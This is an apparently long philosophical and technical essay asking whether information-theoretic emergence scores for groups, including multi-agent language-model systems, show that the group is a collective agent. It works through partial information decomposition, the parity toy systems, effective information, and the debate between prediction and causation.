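# Do high emergence scores show that a group is an agent, or only that its parts are statistically interdependent?

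## What emergence scores measure, and what it means to call a group an agent

An emergence score uses information theory to measure how much the current state of a whole system predicts about its future beyond what its parts predict separately. Researchers have computed such scores for brain recordings, cellular automata, simulated flocks of birds and, more recently, groups of AI agents. These agents are programs built on large language models (AI systems trained on text), and each makes its own choices while working on a common task. The scores belong to the study of emergence, an old and disputed subject in philosophy and science, often summed up as the idea that the whole is more than the sum of its parts.

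A collective agent is a group that is itself an agent, with aims and actions that belong to the group and not only to its members. People already talk about companies, courts and armies this way. When a set of AI programs scores high because its future can be predicted only from the whole set, the score can seem like evidence that the set has become a single agent.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) comes close to this conclusion. Riedl had groups of ten language-model agents guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. No agent saw the others' guesses or knew the group's size, and after each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl scored the groups for emergence and concluded that the right prompts can turn such systems from "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". Under one set of instructions,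 he writes, the groups operate as a "dynamically stable, integrated, goal-directed unit". He attributes no human-like cognition to the agents, and he found emergence under every set of instructions, so his description of the groups under this one rests on more than the score. Still, a goal-directed unit is most of what people mean by an agent, and a reader who sees the phrase next to a high score will easily take the score as proof.

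Whether it could be one depends on what the number measures.

### Information that only the parts together carry

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less, 0.469 bits, because one can mostly guess the result. The general formula for the uncertainty (or entropy) of a variable Y is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

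The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when the two are independent. It is symmetric, so X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, and it doesn't imply that anything travels between them. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) suggests reading it as the strength of the evidence for a statistical model in which X and Y are coupled.

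Synergy is information about a target that several parts carry only jointly. Suppose A and B are independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Learning A alone leaves the chance that C is 1 at one half, because B is still equally likely to match A or differ from it. The same is true of learning B alone. Someone who learns both knows C for certain, so A and B jointly carry 1 bit of information about C, all of it synergy.

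Redundancy is information that several parts each carry on their own. If B is a copy of A and the target is A's value, either one provides all the information and the other adds nothing. Mediano and colleagues illustrate redundancy and synergy with a pair of eyes. Colour is redundant because it remains visible with one eye closed, whereas much of the sense of depth comes from combining two views.

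Most cases are mixtures. Let the target be 1 only when A and B are both 1. Together the two bits settle the target, whose uncertainty is 0.811 bits; each one alone removes 0.311 bits of it. To split such totals, Williams and Beer proposed in 2010 what they called partial information decomposition:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundancy} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}.$$

The unique terms are the information that one part carries and the other lacks. We can measure three quantities (the information each part carries and the information they carry together), but there are four unknowns, so we need a convention for computing one of them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common choice, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts. In the example, this gives 0.311 bits of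 redundancy, no unique information, and 0.5 bits of synergy. There are other conventions, some based on requirements that contradict each other, and Riedl and Rosas accept that none is best in every case.

In this example, subtracting the information each part carries from the information the two carry together leaves 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. This remainder is the synergy minus the redundancy, because the subtraction removes the shared information twice.

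### When a macro-variable counts as emergent

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) builds a theory of emergence on this decomposition by making the target the system's own future. An observer records the states of the system's n parts at regular times. A macro-variable is any quantity computed from all the parts at one moment, such as a group's total error or the centre of a flock. It is emergent if it carries information about the system's future state that no single part carries. Stricter versions of the definition require that no pair, or no group of up to k parts, carries the information either.

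The macro-variable must be computed from the parts because, without this requirement, the tide outside a building could wrongly count as an emergent property of ten language models guessing numbers inside. The tide's current level predicts its next level very well, and the models carry no information about it.

In this theory, a macro-variable that is fully determined by the parts can still carry information that the parts lack, because the theory compares it with the parts taken separately. An observer who knows the state of every part at once can compute the macro-variable, and so can predict at least as well from those states as from the macro-variable, even when it is emergent.

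The central theorem, proved by Rosas and colleagues, is that a system has an emergent macro-variable exactly when its parts have synergy with respect to its future. If there is synergy, the complete list of the parts' states can serve as the macro-variable. It is computed from the parts, and the information it carries about the future beyond what any single part carries is the synergy. Conversely, every macro-variable is a summary of that list, and a summary can't carry more information about the future than the list does. So if the list has no synergy, nothing computed from it is emergent. The same argument shows that the synergy is an upper bound on how emergent any macro-variable can be, and Rosas and colleagues call it the system's emergence capacity. They add that the complete list is rarely an interesting macro-variable and that in practice one looks for a shorter one.

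By the theorem, a group has an emergent macro-variable exactly when its members' states have synergy about its future. Any further conclusion from "emergent", including that the group is an agent, therefore has to follow from that synergy.

Emergence capacity is hard to compute. The number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast with the number of parts that Riedl and Rosas put the full calculation out of reach from six parts on. Riedl therefore took the agents two at a time, computed the synergy in each pair's prediction of the pair's own future, and used the median over all pairs. The other way round the problem is to choose a macro-variable V in advance and apply what the literature calls the practical criterion:

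$$\Psi(V) = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(X^j_t; V_{t+1}).$$

This score is the macro-variable's information about its own next value, minus the sum of each part's information about that value. A positive result counts as emergence. For ten agents, calculating it requires only eleven mutual informations, each between two variables, and no convention about redundancy. In Riedl's experiment, the parts are the agents' guesses (each measured as its difference from an equal share of the target), the macro-variable is the group's total error, and each time step is one round of guessing.

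### The parity example

Rosas and colleagues give a toy system in which the criterion can be worked out by hand. The system has three bits, all random at the start. Their parity is even if the number of 1s is even, and odd otherwise. At each step the system draws a new string of three bits, which has the same parity as the old one with probability 0.9 and the opposite parity with probability 0.1. Within each parity, all strings are equally likely.

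Suppose the current string is 011, which is even. Each of the four even strings (000, 011, 101 and 110) comes next with probability 0.9/4 = 0.225, and each of the four odd strings with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025.

If we know nothing about the present, even and odd are equally likely next, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If we know the present parity, the odds are nine to one, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. The present parity therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the next parity.

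Then the single bits. Suppose an observer sees only that the first bit is 0. The other two are random, so the present parity is as likely to be even as odd, and therefore so is the next one. The first bit carries nothing, and the same goes for the second and the third. Even two of the bits together carry nothing, since the unseen third decides the parity. The practical criterion gives

$$\Psi = 0.531 - 0 - 0 - 0 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

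No single bit carries any information about the future, so all the information in the system is synergy. The emergence capacity is therefore also 0.531 bits, and no macro-variable could score higher than parity.

Only the parity of the three bits taken together carries over from one string to the next, so knowing the entire present string doesn't help predict any single bit of the next one. The first bit, for example, is 0 in half of the even strings and half of the odd ones. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, and describe a variable like parity as a sort of "statistical ghost".

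The score remains 0.531 if the system has 300 bits instead of three. If the probability that parity persists is one half, the present parity doesn't help predict the next one, and the score is zero. If that probability is 0.1, the score is 0.531 again, because a parity that flips nine times in ten is as predictable as one that stays the same nine times in ten. The score therefore measures how well the present of the whole predicts its future, whether the system tends to keep its parity or reverse it.

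The pairwise method that Riedl used to measure emergence capacity would give zero here, because no pair of the three bits carries any information about the future. A system can therefore score zero on one measure of emergence and still show emergence on another.

The practical criterion has its own weakness, because it can miss emergence in groups whose members share a lot of information. Suppose ten agents all see the same signal, which never changes, and each also holds a private bit. The parity of the private bits passes intact from one round to the next. If the macro-variable consists of the signal and the parity, it carries 2 bits about its next value, one of which (the parity) is pure synergy. But the criterion subtracts the signal's 1 bit once for each agent, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8. A positive score guarantees emergence, as Rosas and colleagues prove, but a negative score is inconclusive.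 *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the problem by adding the overcounted redundancy back in stages. For ten parts, the first correction adds nine times the information that all ten share, which here gives the right answer of −8 + 9 = 1 bit. The correction requires choosing a convention for redundancy, which the uncorrected criterion avoids.

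### Downward causation

In a second toy system from Rosas and colleagues, the string's current parity determines the next value of the first bit, which becomes 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd. The other two bits are set by new coin tosses. An observer who sees the whole string can predict the next value of the first bit with certainty, which is 1 bit of information, while an observer who sees only one bit learns nothing about that value.

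Researchers in this field call that downward causation, meaning that the whole's present state predicts a single part's future when no part predicts it alone. The corresponding score takes the information the macro-variable carries about one part's next value, subtracts the information each part carries about that value, and keeps the largest result over all the parts. For this system the score is 1 bit. But the practical criterion for parity is zero, because two fresh coin tosses completely randomize the next parity.

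Philosophers have long used "downward causation" for a whole acting on its own parts, an idea that some of them regard as incoherent. The definition here is much weaker, and an ordinary logic gate wired to three inputs meets it. Critics dispute whether even "causation" is the right word. The definition does capture a real difference from the parity example, because the property of the whole is now reflected in a particular part.

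All of these results depend on how we choose to divide a system into parts. If we describe the three-bit system of the parity example by its parity, second bit and third bit, we lose no information, because we can recover the first bit from those three. But parity is now one of the parts and carries the 0.531 bits by itself, so the practical criterion drops to zero. Mediano and colleagues reply to this objection that a theory about wholes and parts should give different results when the parts change. That seems right, and for groups of AI agents the natural division is usually obvious, with each agent as one part, but the score still depends on that choice.

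### Effective information

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, single out two main quantitative theories of emergence: the one just described and an older one, published by Erik Hoel and his colleagues in 2013, which uses a measure called effective information. To compute it, one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often, by intervention (fixing the state from outside instead of waiting for it to occur), and takes the mutual information between that state and the next. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes it as an intervention-based version of mutual information. In Hoel's theory, emergence is a gain in effective information from describing the system more coarsely. For example, in one four-state system, each of the first three states leads at random to one of those three, and the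 fourth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.811 bits. Grouping the first three states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information rises to 1 bit, a gain of 0.189. The gain arises because the coarse description leaves out the random jumping. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, give this reduction in noise as the general reason for stronger causes at larger scales. The two theories can give different results for the same system. In the parity example, the effective information is 0.531 bits for both the full strings and their parity, and no other grouping of the strings improves on that, so Hoel's gain is zero while the practical criterion is at its highest possible value. Rosas and colleagues object that setting all states equally often gives weight to transitions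 the system may never make, and Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, lists the reliance on effective information among the outstanding issues of his original theory.

### What it takes to be an agent

None of these definitions refers to agency, so asking whether the scores bear on it requires at least a rough idea of what an agent is. On a minimal definition, which is enough here, an agent is something that acts on its own account towards an end.

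To act, a thing must do more than have things happen in it or to it. A sand dune that moves across a desert isn't acting, because the wind moves it. "On its own account" excludes a glove puppet, which moves only because a hand inside it does. The end is what the behaviour is for, and citing it helps explain why the thing did this and not something else. On this view, an agent need not be conscious or have language. A spider qualifies, and perhaps some quite simple machines do too.

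The middle condition is hard to apply to groups. A crowd leaving a stadium empties the stands efficiently, and each person's end is to get home, but we need not suppose that the crowd has an end of its own. It is much more natural to say that a group is doing something when a rowing crew holds a course, or when a company honours a contract signed by managers who have all since left. Riedl's groups fall somewhere between these cases. Hitting the target was the experimenter's purpose, and the instructions gave each agent its part in the task. Calling the group an agent would imply that hitting the target was also the group's own end, in addition to the ten similar ends of its members.

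### Two steps in one

Concluding from a high emergence score that a group is an agent requires two inferences. The first is from statistical dependence to causation by the whole, that is, from the group's state predicting what comes next to the group's state bringing it about. The second is from causation by the whole to agency. The two inferences need different evidence, and either can fail on its own.

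The parity of a group's states can predict its next parity without causing it. Suppose a clerk sits behind a panel of three lamps and keeps a private note that reads "even" or "odd". Every minute he lights a random set of lamps whose number matches the note, and between minutes he changes the note with probability 0.1. The lamps then behave exactly like the three bits of the parity example. Their parity stays the same nine times in ten, each lamp alone is uninformative, and the score is 0.531 bits. If someone watching the panel switches one lamp by hand, the parity changes, but this has no effect on the next parity because the clerk doesn't look at the lamps. The current parity predicts the next one because both depend on the note.

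A second panel replaces the clerk with a circuit that reads the lamps and picks the next pattern by the same rule. When someone switches a lamp on this panel, the next parity follows the change nine times in ten. Someone who only watches the lamps gets the same 0.531 bits from both panels.

Mediano and colleagues start from the joint probabilities of present and future states, and they state that the conclusions one may draw depend on how those probabilities were obtained. A causal reading is legitimate if they come from interventions and some technical conditions hold. Probabilities obtained by observation alone support only claims about prediction, or about causation in the economist Clive Granger's weak sense, in which a cause is whatever helps to forecast an effect. The two readings agree when the observer has measured every relevant variable, but the watcher has not measured the clerk's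 note. Riedl keeps to the predictive reading in his own paper and claims no causal direction beyond the order in time.

So an experimenter who intervenes on the group can make progress in establishing causation, though it would still be arguable whether to credit the whole or the three lamps jointly. Establishing causation is not enough to establish agency, as the panel with the circuit shows. The parity of its lamps affects the next parity, which anyone can check by flipping a switch, but the panel is not an agent. When the parity slips, as it does one time in ten, nothing in the circuit restores it, and the circuit preserves the new parity just as reliably as the old one. The panel therefore has no goal state. Raising the persistence probability from 0.9 to 1 would raise the score to a full bit, the most that parity can carry, without bringing the panel any closer to having a goal.

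## The case that emergence scores track agency

The panel with the circuit scores high but has no goal, so a high emergence score is not enough to show agency. The best-known argument for linking the two starts from an older worry that agents may not really do anything, because their atoms cause all of their behavior.

### Agents and atoms

Hoel's essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* (2018) answers this worry. As Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) recounts, the essay quotes the psychologist William James on the difference between Romeo and iron filings. Filings near a magnet press against whatever stands in their way, whereas Romeo climbs the wall, and the natural explanation is that he wants to reach Juliet. A reductionist will say that "wants" is shorthand for an unmanageably long description of atoms. The philosophical exclusion argument goes further.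 If the atoms are enough to cause the climb, Romeo's desire would be a redundant cause, so all the causal power must lie with the atoms.

Hoel replies that the bottom level doesn't always have the most causal power, if causal power is measured by effective information (how strongly a system's states determine its next states when each state is set equally often). He gave Quanta an example with two groups of ten neurons. A neuron that fires in group A usually makes one of several linked neurons in group B fire, but which one is unpredictable. If six neurons in A fire, about six in B fire next, in almost any of the 210 patterns that have six active neurons. The number of neurons firing in A is therefore a good guide to the number firing in B, even though the exact pattern in A is little help in predicting the exact pattern in B.

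We can put numbers on an idealized version, in which the count carries over exactly and the pattern is completely random. Setting each of the 1,024 patterns in A equally often gives 2.71 bits of effective information. Setting each of the eleven possible counts equally often gives 3.46 bits. (The gain comes from changing which states one sets equally often, a step that critics of the measure dispute.)

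In the online discussion of his essay, Hoel explains how a description could gain information by leaving things out. He compares high-level descriptions to error-correcting codes. Suppose a noisy telephone line flips one bit in ten. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, even though the line is no better. Hoel treats a system's causal structure as the line and a high-level description as a code for using it. On this view, a count of active neurons both compresses the list of neurons and corrects for randomness in which neurons fire.

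Some physicists object that noise is only a name for whatever a model leaves out. Hoel answers that the gain doesn't require noise, as long as several states lead to the same next state. In the four-state system described earlier, the first three states could all lead to the first one instead of jumping at random among themselves. The system would then be deterministic, but its effective information would still be 0.811 bits, and grouping the three states would still raise it to 1 bit.

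Applied to agents, the argument implies that describing them by their beliefs and aims can pick out causes that describing their atoms misses. "Causal emergence is a way of claiming that your agent description is really real," Hoel told Quanta. This follows only if more effective information means more causal power, and if the psychological description of a person has more effective information than the atomic one. No one can check the second premise directly, since no one can list a person's atomic states. Hoel supports it with everyday cases. He says it may be impossible to guess your atomic state at midnight from your atomic state at noon, but anyone can guess that you will be asleep.

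The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta that he could hardly find anything in the essay that an orthodox reductionist would reject, because reductionists also use higher-level descriptions to make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel replied that he was making the stronger claim that higher scales provably have more causal influence. If Hoel is right, large things can be as real as their atoms, but this holds for many large things besides agents. He told Quanta that the measure might also pick out the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets. The argument is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks that agents are unreal, but gives much less help to someone who already accepts that agents and tsunamis both exist and wants to know which of the two a given system resembles.

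Hoel uses a different measure from the emergence score to describe what sets agents apart. He asks the reader to imagine a network with a sparse causal structure, in which signals run only from inputs to outputs. If someone connects the outputs back to the inputs, later events can influence earlier stages, and the causal structure becomes richer. Romeo's brain gets connections of this kind through the world, because when he moves, his view changes, and the new view affects what he does next. A scientist who studied the brain in isolation would never find them. Hoel calls these causal relationships teleological, or apparently so, without deciding which. He would measure them by how much the brain's causal structure changes when it is in contact with its surroundings. This differs from the gain in effective information, and Hoel regrets in the discussion that he had no room to define it formally.

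### Where an agent begins and ends

Larissa Albantakis, who proposed the theory of causal emergence with Hoel and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts with the question of where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. An organism constantly exchanges matter and signals with its surroundings, and the same laws of physics apply to both, so another criterion is needed to determine which part of the world is the agent.

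Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, studies the problem using simulated creatures. Each animat has two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements between them, all of which are on-off units. Blocks fall one at a time, and the animat has to catch those of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of those 13 evolved brains with feedback loops, while the other seven evolved brains in which signals ran only forwards.

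Albantakis compares one brain of each type using Φ (phi), the central quantity of Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness. Φ is roughly the smallest amount of cause-and-effect information that a system loses when cut into parts. Like the emergence scores, Φ compares a whole with its parts, but its probabilities come from interventions. In the brain with feedback, the two hidden elements constrain each other, so any cut loses information and Φ is above zero. In the feedforward brain, at least one part is unconstrained by the rest, so Φ is zero. Albantakis concludes that the brain with feedback contains a causally autonomous entity with its own borders, whereas the feedforward brain is a cascade of switches whose borders are up to the observer.

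Such an analysis can use units larger than the smallest ones available. Tononi's group also computes causal measures for clusters of neurons treated as single units, and Albantakis guesses from brain-imaging studies that causal power in the brain peaks at the scale of columns of about a hundred neurons. If so, the agent is a macro agent, whose borders appear only when we describe the brain at that scale.

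An agent also has to act, which brings back the worry about atoms. If earlier physical events fix every movement, or if some movements are random, the agent seems to have nothing left to contribute. Albantakis accepts that someone who knew the exact state of the universe might predict everything in it. But that person would not have identified any entities, she told Quanta, and identifying them requires causation, meaning facts about what would have changed if something else had been different. It would follow that a movement is the animat's own action to the extent that its causes lie inside an integrated entity, which gives a definite meaning to the condition that an agent acts on its own account.

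The feedforward animat plays the game as perfectly as the other one, but Albantakis writes that we cannot infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed. She writes that we see intentions in the animats because of how our own minds work. She finds a practical link between integration and performance only when the task gets harder. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved brains with higher Φ. Even then, a feedforward brain could in principle do the same job, given enough elements and time.

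She doesn't claim that integration is enough for agency either. The integrated brain in the simple game has at most three mechanisms, and she thinks a system would need an enormous number of them to have goals that mean something to the system itself. On her account, a positive Φ shows that a system is a single entity but doesn't establish whether it has goals.

On this account, a set of elements is an entity only if its Φ is higher than that of any smaller or larger set that overlaps with it. A group overlaps with each of its members, so the group and a member can't both be entities. If ten AI programs became one agent by this test, none of the ten could still be an agent. This is awkward because most people who call a company an agent assume that its employees remain agents too. Hoel's theory is less restrictive, since he leaves open whether the higher level's causal contribution replaces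 that of the lower level or adds to it.

### Agency by degrees

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks agency and cognition come in degrees, on a continuum that runs from active matter (materials whose components move under their own power) through cells and tissues to animals. He thinks experiments should determine where a particular system belongs on it. These experiments apply methods that psychologists developed for animals, such as training, to systems that hardly anyone thinks of training. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) places artificial systems on the same continuum, on the grounds that they too process information, learn and pursue goals.

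Levin also defines an agent's borders by how far its goals extend. A single cell works to keep its own chemistry within limits. When many cells work together to maintain an organ's shape, the goal is larger, and so is the agent. On this view, one agent could be made of others, so there is no need to choose between the group and its members.

A theory of degrees of agency needs a way to measure them, which emergence scores are meant to provide. Pigozzi and Levin describe their score as a measure of "selfhood" or agent integration. In their analogy, ants from one colony coordinate through scent trails and form an emergent self, so they should score higher than the same number of ants taken from different colonies. They report no measurements of ants, but they do cite work in which the same kind of score is lower in patients with brain injuries than in healthy people.

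A string of random bits with a persistent parity gets a positive emergence score, so someone might still doubt that the score measures selfhood. A defender of Levin's view can reply that no single number settles where a system belongs, so researchers have to train the system, observe what it can do, and check whether the score changes as its abilities do. Levin and his colleagues have done this in two studies.

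### Conditioned gene networks

In the earlier study, Federico Pigozzi, Levin and a colleague worked with computer models of gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell. They put the models through Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of training in which Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. The researchers boosted the activity of particular genes and treated the activity of another gene as the response. Before training, boosting one gene produced the response and boosting a second gene did not. After the two had been boosted together repeatedly, boosting the second alone could produce the response.

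The study scored the networks with the same method as the 2026 paper, which adds downward causation to how well the whole predicts its own future. Pigozzi and Levin report that the scores rose after conditioning gave the networks an associative memory. They take this as a sign that learning and emergence promote each other.

A rise in the score after training doesn't establish a loop, because that would also require showing that raising the score improves learning. The finding is still interesting because the score didn't have to respond to memory or training, neither of which appears in its formula.

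### Reinforcement-learning agents

In their 2026 study, Pigozzi and Levin tested whether artificial agents show the same pattern. They trained neural networks on six tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. They used two learning algorithms and two network designs, one with memory and one without, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 240 runs of a million steps each. At intervals they froze the network and recorded it over ten test episodes.

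The parts in this study are 64 artificial neurons in the layer from which the network chooses its actions. That is far too many for a full decomposition, so the researchers split the neurons into two sets, averaged the activity within each set, and computed the score for the two averages. The score therefore measures only the information about the future that the two averages carry jointly, and it would miss a pattern, such as parity, that is spread over many neurons.

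Their first result concerns what they call reward alignment. They described how the score changed over time using features such as its trend, spread and number of peaks, and compressed these into two numbers. They then checked whether the two numbers moved, overall, in the direction associated with higher reward. A reward alignment of 1 means they moved exactly in that direction, and −1 means they moved in the opposite direction.

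| Task | Overall reward alignment |
|---|---|
| Keeping a pendulum upright | 0.99 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1.00 |
| Walking on two legs (simple body) | 0.86 |
| Walking on two legs (seven-part body) | 0.35 |
| Walking on four legs | 0.49 |
| Surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft | −0.95 |

The alignment was close to zero in every task when measured from one step to the next. Pigozzi and Levin infer that the score tracks a slow reorganization of the network rather than its moment-to-moment improvement.

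In five of the six tasks in the table, a bundle of features describing the score's course changed in a reward-related direction. This could happen while the score itself was falling, so the table doesn't show that the score rose with reward. In the survival game, which the researchers rank as the most complex task, the direction was reversed, and they suggest that these agents may have spent longer exploring at the start. The values were significantly higher than those from random projections of the data, but they did not differ significantly from the values for five standard statistics of the same neurons. These statistics include entropy and the size of the activations, and nobody takes activation size as a sign of selfhood.

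In the second result, the researchers gave a machine-learning model the emergence scores from the first 20% of each run and had it predict the reward at the end. In all six tasks, these predictions were better than those from the best of the five standard statistics. All five statistics together gave better predictions than the emergence score in four tasks, equally good ones in one and worse ones in one. Adding the score to the five improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the other three. Pigozzi and Levin conclude that the score is best seen as a compact summary of several weaker signals.

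The five statistics in this comparison don't include early reward, the obvious rival predictor. An agent that is already earning well after a fifth of its training will probably earn well at the end. The choice of algorithm may also be a confound. Each task has forty runs, divided between two algorithms and two designs. If one algorithm tends to finish with higher rewards and also tends to produce a distinctive pattern of scores, the model could predict well just by distinguishing between the algorithms. The paper reports that neither the algorithm nor the design made a significant difference to reward alignment, but that is a different quantity from the scores used for prediction.

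### Learning or agency

Both studies scored systems that the researchers already knew could learn. A test of whether a score tracks agency should also include systems that have no goals.

All 240 runs in the reinforcement-learning study trained a network to earn reward, and the study compared the emergence score only with other statistics of the same networks. It therefore didn't compare systems that have goals with systems that lack them. The runs did differ in success, so the study offers some evidence of how competent agents differ from incompetent ones. But a program that keeps dropping its pendulum has the same goal, if any, as one that keeps it upright. For the gene networks, Pigozzi and Levin describe comparing the same networks before and after conditioning. This shows how training changes the score, but not that the networks had a goal at either time.

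Learning could explain both results without agency. A program that learns to forecast tomorrow's temperature from today's readings may reorganize itself a great deal, but it pursues no goal. If its emergence score changed as the reinforcement-learning agents' scores did, the changes would indicate learning in general rather than agency. Another useful control is a network trained on random rewards, which constantly adjusts itself but has no task to learn. For gene networks, one could deliver the same boosts at separate times, so that the network gets the stimulation but has no association to learn.

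Levin could answer that this contrast between learning and agency begs the question. If agency is a continuum, a system that can learn is already some way up from inert matter, so a score that rises with learning rises with a modest form of agency. This answer is consistent, but it depends on first accepting the continuum. Someone who thinks an agent needs a goal of its own can agree that the gene networks formed a memory and still see no reason yet to think they have a goal. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the score to rise with learning.

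Pigozzi and Levin write that their results can't establish whether emergence drives learning, and they plan to intervene on emergence to find out. They go further on agency, suggesting that reinforcement-learning agents "establish selves" as they settle into a preferred state, and that the score may capture this. This suggestion infers agency from the score, but tentatively, and for single AI agents rather than groups. The study doesn't test the claim about selves, and its results would have been the same if the score captured only how far training had reorganized the network.

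### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

"Emergence scores track agency" can mean at least three things. A high score could be sufficient for agency, so that anything that scores high is an agent. It could be necessary, so that only things that score high are agents. Or it could be evidence, making agency more probable without guaranteeing it.

None of these researchers argues that a high emergence score is enough to make a group an agent. In reply to a commenter, Hoel wrote that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, but that he doubts purposive behaviour could exist without causal emergence. Albantakis likewise treats integration as necessary for an agent but far from sufficient for intrinsic goals. Levin's continuum has no threshold for a score to pass. The claim that a high score is sufficient often comes from readers, who infer it when they see the words "emergent" and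 "collective" together.

The claim that a group needs a high score to be an agent is more plausible, and it would be useful because a low score could then rule groups out. But the claim has to specify a measure. Hoel uses the gain in effective information and Albantakis uses Φ, and neither is the practical criterion. Hoel's gain and the practical criterion give opposite results for the parity example, so the rule "no emergence, therefore no agent" would exclude the same three bits under one measure but not the other. The practical criterion can't support this rule anyway, because a negative result on it is inconclusive. The feedforward animat is a test case for Φ because it pursues its goal perfectly with a Φ of zero. Anyone who counts it as an agent has a counterexample. Albantakis would say that it isn't an agent, because it contains no unit that could act on its own account.

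How strong the evidence is depends on two frequencies. Bayes's rule for updating a belief gives

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{not agent}\mid\text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{not agent})} \times \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{not agent})}.$$

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that nine in ten agents score high and that we start at even odds that a group is an agent. A high score then moves us from 50% to only 53% if eight in ten non-agents also score high, but to 90% if one in ten does. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on how often things without goals score high, which studies of learning systems leave open. For a group of AI agents, the relevant non-agents would be other groups, such as crowds, markets and sets of programs that merely share an input. The neurons in the reinforcement-learning study and the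 genes in the conditioning study are parts of a single network, so we can learn little from them about how often such groups score high.

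## The case that the scores show only statistical interdependence

One way to test whether the scores reveal agents is to count how often crowds and markets score high. A sceptic can also object to how researchers calculate the scores. They usually use observed data, which show what predicts what but not what causes what. The scores also depend on the analyst's choices, and the formulas don't distinguish a group that succeeds from one that fails.

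### Prediction and causation

A falling barometer helps to forecast a storm, so it counts as a cause in Granger's weak sense, even though pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Rosas and colleagues accept this limit for their own theory and write that, with observational data, causality "ought to be understood in the Granger sense". They describe an emergent macro-variable as one whose causal influence is "not mediated by any of the parts", but when researchers have only observed a group without intervening, that influence is only predictive.

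The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge. The lowest is association (which variables go together), followed by intervention (what happens if someone changes one of them) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Scores from observed data measure only association, which is why the clerk's panel and the circuit's panel both get 0.531 bits.

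Observation can also miss causation. Suppose the circuit never slips and its panel starts with an even number of lit lamps. The number will then always be even. Because its parity never varies, it carries no information and the score is zero, yet switching one lamp by hand would make every later number odd. Hoel makes a similar complaint about a ring of logic gates in which each gate copies the state of the one before it. Every gate fully determines the next one's state, but the mutual information depends entirely on how varied the starting states were.

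The obvious reply is to intervene. According to Comolatti and Hoel, Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information to do this, using random perturbations to get beyond statistical dependence. Intervening distinguishes the two panels. If an experimenter sets the lamps to each of the eight patterns equally often and records what comes next, the circuit still scores 0.531 bits, but the clerk, who ignores the lamps, scores zero.

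Effective information combines two properties of a system with n states:

$$\text{EI} = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}).$$

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if the successors are spread evenly. The two versions of the four-state system described earlier lose information in different ways. When three of the states jump at random among themselves, determinism is 0.406 and degeneracy is 0. When all three lead to the first one, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.594. Determinism minus degeneracy is 0.406 in both versions, which gives 2 × 0.406 = 0.811 bits.

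### Objections to effective information

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that the interventions in Hoel's original theory are often ambiguous. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid that may have opposite effects on the heart. Raising the total has no definite effect unless we specify which kind to raise. Hoel's theory removes the ambiguity by averaging equally over all the ways of realizing a macro-state, which Eberhardt and Lee call ad hoc. In their three-state system, the theory merges two states even though one leads to a particular successor seven times in ten and the other splits roughly evenly between two successors.

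Groups of AI agents have the same problem. An experimenter who wants to set a group's total to ten above the target could make one agent guess ten too high, or make each of ten agents guess one too high. The agents may well react differently in the two cases, so "the effect of the total" could be an average of different effects.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that the result depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. In another three-state system, maximizing effective information merges two states when the analyst looks one step ahead, but none when looking two steps ahead. They trace this to the equal weighting of states, which the experimenter imposes on the system. They compare the result to the capacity of a communication line, which a real sender may not use in full. On their view, the theory identifies potential emergence, and whether a system actually exhibits it remains an empirical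 question.

They leave open whether Hoel's theory describes the world or an investigator's model of it, and refer readers to the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, who argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic form of emergence. If he is right, a macro-level description can be more informative to an investigator without adding anything to what the system does. Romeo's desire would then be an excellent variable for explaining why he climbs the wall, but it wouldn't be a further cause alongside his atoms.

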